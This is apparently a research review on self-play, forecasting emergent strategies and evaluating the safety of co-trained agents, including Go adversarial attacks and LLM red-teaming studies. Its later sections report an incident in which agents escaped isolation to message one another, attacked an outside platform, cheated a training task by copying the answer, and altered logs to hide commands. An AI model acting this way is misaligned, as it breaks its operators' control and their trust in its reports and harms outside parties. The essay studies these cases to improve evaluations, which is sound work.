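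In the main experiment, warriors evolved in rounds. The winner of each round became a permanent opponent, and the next warrior had to do well against all the earlier champions together. Kumar and colleagues ran this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-designed warriors not used in their evolution. Later champions beat or drew with a larger share of the human designs than earlier champions did.

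The champions from different runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human warriors, though not in their code. Kumar and colleagues compare this with the separate evolution of eyes in different animals. The similarity suggests that Core War favours a general-purpose style, which can evolve from many starting points and be implemented in many ways. If so, the late champions don't depend on any particular early one, just as EQU in Avida did not depend on any particular simpler function.

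However, the effect is weak. It appears only in statistics across many runs, and if the trend continued, full convergence would take exponentially many rounds. Part of the slowdown within each run also comes from the training setup, because each new opponent matters less as old ones accumulate.

Ordinary cycling did not disappear either. Groups of three champions that beat one another in a circle were 77% less common when each warrior faced all previous champions than when it faced only the latest one. The champions became more general in both cases, so a growing set of opponents can't be the only cause of the improvement.

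Another likely cause is that Kumar and colleagues started every search with all the previous champions, whether or not the new warrior had to fight them. Old champions could serve as opponents, which affects the incentive, or as code to modify, which affects discovery. A run with the opponents from a late round but no earlier code to start from could separate these roles. Kumar and colleagues did not report one.

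They did test something close to it within each round. Their usual method kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, even if it was weak overall, so that the model could build on it later. When they kept only the single best warrior, the search produced worse champions, especially in later rounds. Stepping stones still seem to help when a language model proposes the changes, at least in a language it knows poorly.

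### Attackers that repeat themselves

Two small experiments from November 2026 measured how much variety attackers lose during training. The first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender. Each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. The attacker's reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, with no bonus for trying something different.

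To measure variety, Tava used a separate model to turn each attack into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar content. It then averaged the distance between attacks written for the same request. After 12 rounds, three runs had lost 37% to 39% of their initial variety. Meanwhile, the share of test requests for which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

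Once the attackers in this experiment had found a few successes, they had plenty to learn from. This kind of training requires groups of attempts that contain both a success and a failure, and the share of such groups rose from 39% to 89%. In two of the runs, the attackers' attempts became more varied early on, before the attackers concentrated on what worked.

One broad type of attack fell from 53% of successes in the first three updates to 16% in the last three, while another rose from 14% to 63%. This looks like one level replacing another, but it might also have happened if the defender had never changed, because the second type could have worked better from the start.

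The study has several weaknesses. Tava stopped training early, partly for budget reasons, after seeing results that already pointed to a loss of variety. A single automated judge decided which attacks succeeded, and Tava did not compare the results with those from a fixed defender. Attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to score as more similar on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss of variety was between 28% and 32%.

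Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then added the missing comparison, with one run for each of three attackers. The first attacker faced a defender that kept learning, and the second faced a fixed defender. The third also faced a learning defender, but learned at half the rate itself.

| Training condition | Variety left after 12 attacker updates | Variety left after 24 attacker updates |
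|---|---|---|
| Defender learning | 89.1% | 55.2% |
| Defender frozen | 49.6% | 51.9% |
| Defender learning, attacker at half the learning rate | 99.5% | 70.5% |

The attacker trained against a frozen defender lost variety sooner than the one whose defender kept learning, and both ended with about equally little. An improving defence therefore isn't needed to narrow the range of attacks, and the reward is the more likely cause. Attacks that resembled successes from the previous update were about 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than others, so training kept favouring similar attacks. By the last few updates, at least four in five training attacks in both runs opened with the same four words.

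A defender that changes may delay this by making a favourite attack less reliable, which gives the attacker a reason to try others. There is a hint of this effect in the frozen-defender run, where the attacker kept alternating between the two main types of attack, while the attacker facing a learning defender came to rely mainly on the newer type. But the runs in the first study also had learning defenders, and in one of them the newer type made up only 32% of successes at the end. Runs vary too much for a single pair to show that the change of type depended on the defender.

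Even the timing is uncertain, because the first two runs in the table already differed in variety by 16 percentage points at the defender's first update, and their set-ups were identical until then. The defender also learned little from each update, which made only about 12 small adjustments, so a defender that adapted faster might have had a larger effect.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's on a much larger scale. Each of Tava's attackers trained against one defender, the condition in which Wallace and colleagues also saw attackers narrow their range of attacks. A pretrained model starts with many possible attacks because of its knowledge of human writing, but rewarding only success can quickly concentrate it on a few.

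### What pretraining leaves in place

Pretraining weakens discovery dependence most where people have already written about the behaviour. Seekers that already know what ramps are for can skip the millions of episodes it takes to discover their use by accident. Pretraining helps much less in Redcode. An attacker that has learned to refuse may need help before it can discover anything. In each case, discovery depends on how often the model produces the behaviour at the start of self-play, which can be far less often than expected from its general ability.

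Pretraining's effect on incentive dependence is harder to see, because an agent that already knows a strategy can use it before it needs to. A hider whose pretraining data described box surfing might lock every box and ramp in its first game. But in the invented hide-and-seek game, the extra locks lose the hider points against seekers that only chase. Training on the score would tend to remove the extra locking, and the hider would need it again only once seekers had started to use ramps.

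Pretraining can change which strategy appears first without changing which one is rewarded. Where training follows the reward, incentive dependence should remain, because opponents still determine which strategies are worth keeping. The dips in GPT-Red's success rate fit this account. Its attackers could already write many kinds of attack, yet they switched to another kind when the defender made the current one less effective.

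Agents that learn only through written notes are less constrained. In *AgentGarten*, no training step adjusts the model based on its score, so a hider that locked ramps because it had read about them could keep locking them even if no seeker ever touched one.

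## What can be forecast about the next level

If OpenAI's researchers had paused hide-and-seek training at 300 million episodes to forecast the next 100 million, they could have tried to predict how strong the agents would become, in what order new levels would appear, when the next one would arrive, or what it would be. A good forecast of one doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the others. Strength is usually the easiest to forecast, and the content of the next level is the hardest.

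### Strength

Most forecasts of strength use Elo ratings. On the usual chess scale, a 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

A scaling law is a formula that links performance to a resource such as computing power. Researchers fit it to small training runs and use it to predict larger ones. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then looked at the best agent for each amount of training compute. On every board, ten times as much compute added about 500 rating points, until the agents approached perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results from small boards accurately predicted results on larger ones.

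Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, with six training runs for each setting. They express a rating as 400 log₁₀ γ, where γ is the agent's playing strength. An agent's expected score is its share of the two players' combined strength. If the rating rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute C, then γ is proportional to C^α. An agent with compute Cᵢ then has an expected score against one with compute Cⱼ of

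E = 1/(1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α),

provided each uses the best network size for its compute. They measured α in their own games and calculated it for Hex from Jones's results. The expected scores below follow from the formula.

| Game | α | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | Expected score with ten times the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | 71% | 95% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
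| Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |

Strength also rose with network size when compute was plentiful, with exponents of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. These are strikingly close, given that a Connect Four player has at most seven moves to choose from and a Pentago player up to 288. But the exponent for Hex is more than twice as large, and Neumann and Gros don't know why. A forecaster would therefore have to measure the exponent in the game of interest before using it.

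Later work supports the general pattern. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites a similar relationship between compute and ratings in historical chess and Go programs. Neumann and Gros also cite the humanoid footballers that Liu, Lever and colleagues trained, whose ratings appear to rise with the logarithm of their experience. Those players first crowded around the ball and later passed it, so strength can rise steadily while behaviour moves from one level to the next.

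*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts at much larger scales. The study turned two single-player games, Starpilot and Craftax, into contests by comparing two agents' scores on the same level. At ten times the compute used to fit the law, the forecasts were wrong by 41 and 45 rating points. At a hundred times, both were about 80 points too high, an error of 11 percentage points in the expected win rate.

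The pattern did not hold in checkers or in Oware, another board game. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that ratings in both games rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. Players in these games gradually remove pieces, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. The larger Oware networks evaluated these endings more accurately and the openings less accurately, although openings matter more because search can solve most endings. The largest network learned the openings early in training and later got worse at them. The repeated endings may explain the fall in ratings, but leaving late positions out of the training data did not solve the problem. A law fitted to the smaller networks would have wrongly predicted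 further improvement.

Jones had wondered whether ratings would spike when an agent reached a key insight. They didn't, though Jones warns that this may be special to Hex. Even when ratings rise smoothly, behaviour may not change smoothly. In Craftax, agents with little compute mostly improved at fighting. With about three times as much, they learned to enter a dungeon and largely stopped fighting, because on the first level they could get in without it. A rating alone could not have shown what had changed. The switch happened just below the range of compute that Zheng and colleagues used to forecast ratings, so it doesn't show that the forecasts missed a change of level.

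### Order

OpenAI's three main runs went through the six levels in the same order, but three runs are too few to show how reliable that order is. Researchers would need 29 runs with the same order to be 95% confident that fewer than one run in ten would follow a different one.

The variants of the game add some support. When the researchers rewarded hiders for eating food while out of sight, the agents went through the first four levels in the usual order. The number of levels varied more. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports that all six appeared in one-against-one games with a fixed number of boxes, provided the walls varied. Without walls, the agents reached four levels when team sizes varied and only two when each team had one player. A forecaster might therefore correctly identify which level would come next but wrongly expect it to appear. Similarly, only a quarter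 of the phage populations evolved to use the new protein.

Training runs agree less when nothing favours one order over another. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to calculate 16 binary digits, each of which depended on three input digits. No output digit built on another, and runs with different seeds learned them in different orders. AlphaZero's split between two replies to the Ruy Lopez has a similar explanation, since McGrath and colleagues note that there is little theoretical difference between the two replies.

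If forts come before ramp use in nearly every run, researchers can expect the same order in the next run, whether ramp use depends on forts or is just harder to learn. The reason for the order matters when they change the game. An easier ramp could reverse the order if seekers learn to use ramps late only because climbing is difficult, but probably not if they have no use for ramps until hiders build forts.

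Difficulty can also be a poor guide to what agents learn first. Neumann and Gros (2024) found that Connect Four agents judged the most common positions most accurately, although these were the hardest for a conventional program to solve. Common positions tend to come early, when the most possibilities remain. How often an agent meets a situation may therefore matter more than how hard it is, and in self-play this frequency depends partly on the opponent.

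Researchers also cannot always deduce the order of learning from the logic of the task. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ten tasks with known step-by-step solutions, such as addition and finding the shortest path. In some cases, the models appeared to learn a step at the same time as its prerequisite in the standard solution.

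### Timing

In hide-and-seek, the longest wait for any of the first four levels was 75 million episodes, but surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after ramp defence. A cautious team that waited twice as long as the longest earlier gap would have stopped training 150 million episodes after ramp defence, about 120 million too early to see surfing.

A long plateau is weak evidence that a sequence has ended, even under simple assumptions. Suppose a discovery has the same small chance of happening in every episode, and 200 million episodes pass without one. If the average wait were 67 million episodes, a gap that long would still occur 5% of the time, so researchers could rule out only shorter average waits with 95% confidence. They would have little reason to expect the next 200 million episodes to pass without a discovery too.

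The chance of a discovery may also grow during the plateau, because a network can make progress that does not yet affect its score. In six of the ten tasks that Naidu and colleagues studied, performance barely improved over a wide range of compute and then improved rapidly. Before the rapid improvement, simple probes could detect useful intermediate results inside the networks, such as the carried digit in binary addition. Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features".

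Erasing one quiet feature, the carried digit, from a network that could add 16-digit binary numbers raised its loss, a measure of error, from less than a billionth to 0.03. Erasing random information made almost no difference. Erasing another quiet feature from the same network had no effect, so not all of them were important. Seekers may have built up similar hidden progress before they learned to surf, but OpenAI did not report probes that could detect it.

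Small changes to a game can greatly affect how long a strategy takes to emerge. In one variant of hide-and-seek, food reappeared at random within a central square, and hiders needed a fort large enough to enclose the square. The hiders learned to build one after 15 billion samples of experience when the square's sides were one-sixth as long as the play area's, and after 45 billion when they were one-fifth as long. At one-quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Researchers who had seen only the first two results could easily have expected the third version to take longer, without expecting a different strategy.

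When a level appears depends partly on chance, even with identical settings. Baherwani and colleagues examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of the language model Pythia to find when each run learned to continue a repeated sequence. Larger models learned this earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at different times. Some runs of the smaller models never learned it, though all ten did at each of the two largest sizes. A forecast should therefore give a range of times and a probability that the level never appears.

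### Content

Anyone can work out the next best response from a complete payoff table. In the invented hide-and-seek game, removing the column for surfing makes the table incomplete. The hiders still build forts, the seekers use ramps, and the hiders lock the ramps. The seekers can then earn 0.15 by chasing or 0.20 by using ramps, so they keep trying the ramps. The hiders score 0.80 and can't do better either, so the calculation gives an equilibrium and the sequence appears to be over.

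The numbers in the smaller table and the calculation are correct, but adding back the missing column shows that the seekers can earn 0.65 by surfing. OpenAI's researchers were in a similar position when they expected ramp defence to be the last level. Analysing the strategies they knew about more carefully would not have helped, because they did not know about surfing.

They made a second wrong forecast in the food-protection game, which they had designed to encourage large, complex forts. The hiders instead trapped the seekers by pushing them into a corner during the preparation phase, when seekers couldn't move. The researchers had written the rule that kept the seekers still, but had not foreseen that it would make them easy to push.

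Designers would find it hard to forecast strategies by listing every affordance in advance, because strategies usually combine several. Surfing relies on three: an agent can climb from a ramp onto a box, grab the box it is standing on, and push itself along without touching the ground. If an environment had 30 affordances, there would be 4,060 ways to choose three of them and 27,405 ways to choose four. Most combinations would be useless, but which ones are useful depends on what the opponents are doing, so the designers would have to check them again after every level. They would also miss affordances created by simulator errors, such as the one that let hiders push ramps out of the play area.

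Language models have an even longer list. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, point out that a model's ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to give it the right input. They cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that the right inputs could get the game to discuss any topic, so a product that seemed to have one purpose gave them access to the whole model.

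Researchers can sometimes predict what the next level will have to achieve without knowing what the agents will do to achieve it. Once hiders had locked the ramps, any new strategy that helped the seekers would need to get them past the shelter walls or stop the hiders from finishing a shelter. In the food game, successful hiders would clearly have to keep the seekers away from the food. Researchers can use such forecasts to decide which outcomes to watch for.

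### Whether sudden abilities are real

Researchers have had a related dispute about language models, which are usually trained without an opponent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* concluded that researchers cannot predict abilities that appear only in large models simply by extrapolating from small ones. Ganguli and colleagues contrasted these abilities with a model's overall loss on text, which falls predictably as models grow. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

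One example is Gopher, a DeepMind model. On a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%, versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. But the largest version was more than 40 times the size of the small ones, so scores could have risen gradually between those sizes.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of measure creates many of these jumps. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of completely correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, and by the time p is 0.95 it has reached 60%. The model improves steadily, but a score that counts only perfect answers stays low for a long time and then rises sharply.

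As evidence for this view, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that all-or-nothing scores jump sharply where the probability of each correct token, or piece of text, changes smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues also reported that most measures in a large collection of tests showed no emergent abilities, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that they set a very strict threshold for counting an ability as emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps might be genuine, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

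Repeated training runs have since made the dispute easier to settle. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. If that share rises from 45% to 55%, the most common outcome switches from failure to success, and a researcher who trains only one network of each size may see a sudden jump.

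The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create the split. They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters, though to save computing power they reset its final layers 80 times instead of training 80 models from scratch. Their results challenge both sides of the dispute, because a single model can really have or lack an ability, but its size may determine only the probability of learning it.

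Baherwani and colleagues give further evidence that some jumps are real. Within a single run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose abruptly as the model learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement, so part of the seemingly sudden new ability came from one component that the earlier version lacked.

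If a component appears before an ability, researchers can use it as a warning that the ability is coming. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Small models first develop a component that attends to the previous word. In 30 runs with the same settings, the ability appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The component appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs developed it in almost exactly the order in which they gained the ability. A fall in loss predicted that order equally well but came only 50 steps before the ability.

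Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new models and a new artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 runs. The rule failed in a language where attending to the previous word was useful for another reason. It forecast the ability in all ten runs where Howe had made the ability impossible to learn, because the component had formed anyway. These false forecasts disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of the ability itself.

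This is a good result for one ability in very small models. But Howe had to know in advance which ability to forecast and which component came before it, so the method can only forecast when an already identified ability will appear.

### When the opponent changes too

Hide-and-seek has its own all-or-nothing measure, because hiders earn a reward only when all of them are out of sight. If each of three hiders independently stays hidden with probability 0.8, the team succeeds 51% of the time. At 0.95, it succeeds 86% of the time. The argument about measures therefore applies here too, but the reward also affects what the agents learn, whereas changing how researchers score a finished language model doesn't change what it learned. If partial progress earns no reward, training may stall, so the plateau can reflect a real halt in learning as well as the choice of measure.

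Variation between seeds probably matters more when both sides learn, because reaching a late level may require several earlier ones to appear in the same run. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of happening in time, all three will happen in only 51% of runs. Forecasts of distant levels should therefore be less confident than forecasts of the next one.

Ratings remain useful if researchers test agents against opponents that stay the same. Jones could do this in Hex because a program that plays perfectly on small boards already existed. Hide-and-seek has no such program. Jones also notes that ratings can mislead when strategies cycle.

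Early warnings carry over less well, because an agent may have every component of a skill and still have no reason to use it. Researchers who saw that seekers could climb and drag objects might expect ramp use at any moment, but seekers would gain little from it while hiders stayed in the open. This would produce false alarms like those in Howe's experiment. A useful warning would have to track both whether agents can perform the new behaviour and whether it would help them against their current opponents.

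A changing opponent also creates a kind of sudden change that the dispute over language models does not cover. In the invented game, the seekers' payoffs change smoothly as forts spread, but their best response switches completely from chasing to using ramps once about 15% of hiders build forts. Neither the choice of measure nor the random seed causes this switch. Researchers who knew the payoffs could predict it by tracking how common forts had become, but they could not have predicted surfing this way until somebody had thought of it.

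## How to evaluate the safety of agents trained together

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something harmful, such as breaking into a computer. Developers usually run it on a single checkpoint, in a fixed set of situations, against whatever opponents exist at the time. When agents train together, such a test measures only their current level of behaviour. A harmful strategy may not appear because nothing rewards it yet.

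Suppose climbing over walls were the harmful behaviour in hide-and-seek. An evaluator who tested the seekers after 20 million episodes would have seen no climbing, because the hiders hadn't yet built any shelters, but would have seen it by running the same test at 105 million episodes.

The early result has two possible explanations. The seekers may be able to climb but have no reason to, so the evaluator could build a shelter by hand and see whether they climb in. If they don't, they may lack the skill, and the evaluator could keep training them with the shelter there and measure how long they take to learn. A seeker that needs a thousand episodes is much closer to climbing than one that needs 75 million. But both tests require the evaluator to have already thought of climbing.

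### Testing while training continues

A simple improvement is to repeat the tests on checkpoints throughout training. This can reveal a behaviour soon after it appears and show whether it is becoming more common. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that such a record can contain a lot of information and that a company can easily overlook it.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent has to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. The company had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an AI development platform, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

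OpenAI then searched the training records of the models involved. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to the task. In another example from training, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the place that held the original, copied the answer and earned a reward. Training therefore reinforced the cheating, which would have looked like progress on a graph of the reward.

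Evaluators therefore need to track behaviour as well as reward, and to choose the right measures. In the same training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. Anyone who tracked only the total would have missed the change. Similarly, the distance the ramp moved was a poor measure of ramp use in the quadrant game.

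Evaluators also need records they can trust. METR found that some agents had learned to make a log show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts it assessed contained at least one successful substitution, all on a small scale. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see.

According to their written reasoning, the agents tried to hide evidence because they assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check.

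Repeated tests mostly find what evaluators already know to look for. OpenAI got better at recognising the behaviour in old training records only after the incident had shown what it looked like. In another case that month, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

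A test can also be too short. In ExploitGym, agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board, so a test with a tighter limit on reasoning would have shown less of this behaviour in the same model.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Evaluators can also freeze the agent and train an exploiter against it. AlphaStar's developers used exploiters during training, and OpenAI uses GPT-Red in a similar way to test language models.

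An exploiter gives an estimate of exploitability, which is how much more an agent's best possible opponent can score than it would against perfect play. In symbols, the exploitability of a policy π is

max over a of u(a, π) − v,

where u(a, π) is opponent a's average score against π and v is the opponent's score when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. The earlier program that played rock in half its games therefore has an exploitability of 0.3, the score of an opponent that always plays paper. An exploiter that had learned to play half paper and half rock would score only 0.1. Any exploiter therefore gives a minimum for how badly the agent can lose, and the true figure may be much higher.

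The most detailed evidence on this method comes from KataGo, a Go program that learns by self-play, like AlphaZero. It searches possible continuations before each move, and researchers measure this search in "visits". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked the strongest version available at the time. They estimate that with 4,096 visits per move it was already much stronger than any human player.

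Their exploiter, which they call an adversary, played ordinary games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The exploiter started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to the full-strength version, so the researchers started it against an early KataGo checkpoint and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

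The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It secured one corner of the board and left a few stones in the area KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed too early, and the adversary also passed, which ended the game. Under the computer Go rules KataGo had trained with, territory containing enemy stones earned no points, so the adversary's corner was enough to win.

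Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often did not lower that estimate until one move before the capture.

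This cyclic attack won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the protected version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

The cyclic attack worked just as well on KataGo without the new rule, so the weakness predated the rule. But while the passing trick won nearly every game, an adversary could gain little from learning another attack. An exploiter may therefore reveal only the easiest weakness, and evaluators have to block that one and train again to find the next.

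Both adversaries beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, who would have had no chance against KataGo, so the three form a cycle. One of the strongest players in the world lost to two very weak ones, even though Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top account suggests that cycles become rarer among very strong players. A high rating therefore does not rule out a serious weakness.

People could use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

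### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo now used 4,096 visits.

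Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* First, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. Second, they trained a strong Go program with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge.

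They then trained new adversaries against every defended version.

| Version attacked | Defence | Adversary's win rate | Version's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice from attack positions | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice from attack positions | 91% (a new kind of attack) | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same, with positions from newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
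| KataGo after nine rounds | Training in turn with an adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Training in turn with an adversary | 81% (separately trained adversary) | 512 |
| Transformer program | Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The win rates are not directly comparable, because more search usually makes these programs harder to beat. All but one of the attacks in the table were variations on the ring. A human player would defend against all the variations in much the same way, but a version of KataGo that had learned to handle one ring often failed against another with a different arrangement of stones inside it. In the remaining attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position.

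The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row used less than 5% as much compute as its target, but it won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes much less compute than finding a new attack. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side. The researchers think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

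The nine rounds also show how a weak adversary can make a defence look better than it is. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. An evaluator who had stopped after one of those rounds could have concluded that the defence was working. But the ninth adversary beat every earlier version, so the researchers think the three weaker adversaries had got stuck during training.

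Since the transformer failed too, the convolutional network can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy can exploit. Tesauro warned of the same problem in backgammon in 1995. Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods with more varied opponents, such as PSRO, might find cyclic attacks automatically and remove the weakness.

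As of mid-2024, none of the defences tested for KataGo could withstand a newly trained adversary. Later versions may be more robust.

Testing a frozen agent with an exploiter shows how the agent can fail now, but not what it would learn in response. To look for the agent's own next level, evaluators would have to let it keep training against the exploiter in a secure environment. For a language model, they also have to define which actions are harmful before they can reward an exploiter for causing them, whereas in Go the adversary only needs to win.

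### How many clean runs are enough

One training run can miss a level that another would reach, so evaluators also need to repeat the training with new random seeds. As in the removal tests, if a level appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs without the harmful level, the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

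p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without the harmful level | Highest rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Three runs, the number behind the main hide-and-seek curves, therefore can't rule out a level that appears in more than half of runs. For n runs, the limit is close to 3/n once n reaches about 30, so reducing it to a tenth takes ten times as many runs.

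The formula assumes that the evaluator always notices the harmful level when it appears. If the test detects it only half the time, the limits double, and 30 clean runs are consistent with a rate as high as 19%. This matters for tests that use exploiters, because exploiters can get stuck, as three of Tseng and colleagues' nine adversaries did.

The runs must also be independent. Ten thousand test episodes with one checkpoint can measure that checkpoint's behaviour precisely, but they are weak evidence of how often training produces such a checkpoint. Similarly, the 1,200 agents on the message board don't count as 1,200 separate tests, because they came from a few models and read one another's messages.

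Even if an agent passes many tests, the results apply only to the conditions tested. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against the new KataGo network, which put its true win rate below 6% at 95% confidence. That bound was valid only for that version of the adversary, and further training raised the win rate to 47%.

The length of training matters in the same way. If thirty hide-and-seek runs all stopped before surfing appeared, evaluators could not tell from them what longer runs would produce.

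The setting of a test also affects its result. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. That result is reassuring for customers, but it doesn't apply to research, where the incident happened.

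Thirty full training runs of the largest language models would be far too expensive. Developers can repeat smaller runs, but these may never reach the later levels. It may be more efficient to vary the conditions so that a level is easier to reach. In the quadrant game, there is a 42% chance that three runs with random starting positions would all fail to reach ramp defence, but every run reached it when the positions were chosen by the best method. Introducing new opponents can also help.

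### Finding and removing affordances

Evaluators can also list what the environment allows agents to do. This can reveal a dangerous possibility before any agent has learned to use it. The hard part is recognising which ordinary functions could have another use.

The ExploitGym agents had no messaging tool, but they could install software packages through a shared service called Artifactory. According to METR, this let them create folders in a storage area that other agents could see, which they used to send messages. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. An audit that listed only "agents can install packages" would have missed that agents could also communicate.

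An audit should also look for situations that give agents a reason to misuse what they have. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), and some were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that can solve its task honestly has much less reason to look for another way to pass, so OpenAI could have reduced the incentive by removing the impossible tasks, even without knowing about the folders.

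Once evaluators find a dangerous affordance, they can remove it and see what the agents do next. If the harmful behaviour depends on that affordance alone, it should stop. But agents may find another way to achieve the same result, as the second adversary did after KataGo's passing rule stopped the first.

In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that agents in training had broken into its Artifactory system and set up an earlier message board. It cleared the board, fixed the vulnerability by 6 July and resumed training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Two days later, agents had created a new board by a completely different method.

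The fix removed one route but left the agents with a shared service and a reason to communicate. After the attack, OpenAI blocked the agents' access to Artifactory and then removed the service from that part of its research system. Removing a service is more reliable than removing one route because nobody has to predict every use of the service. However, it also takes away a tool that agents need for legitimate work, so developers can't respond to every risk this way.

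### What developers and outside evaluators do now

OpenAI already uses most of these methods to some extent. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) divides the company's work into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. The first two mainly measure what models do under the incentives they already face. Audits are the most similar to using exploiters, because they can create situations that training did not include.

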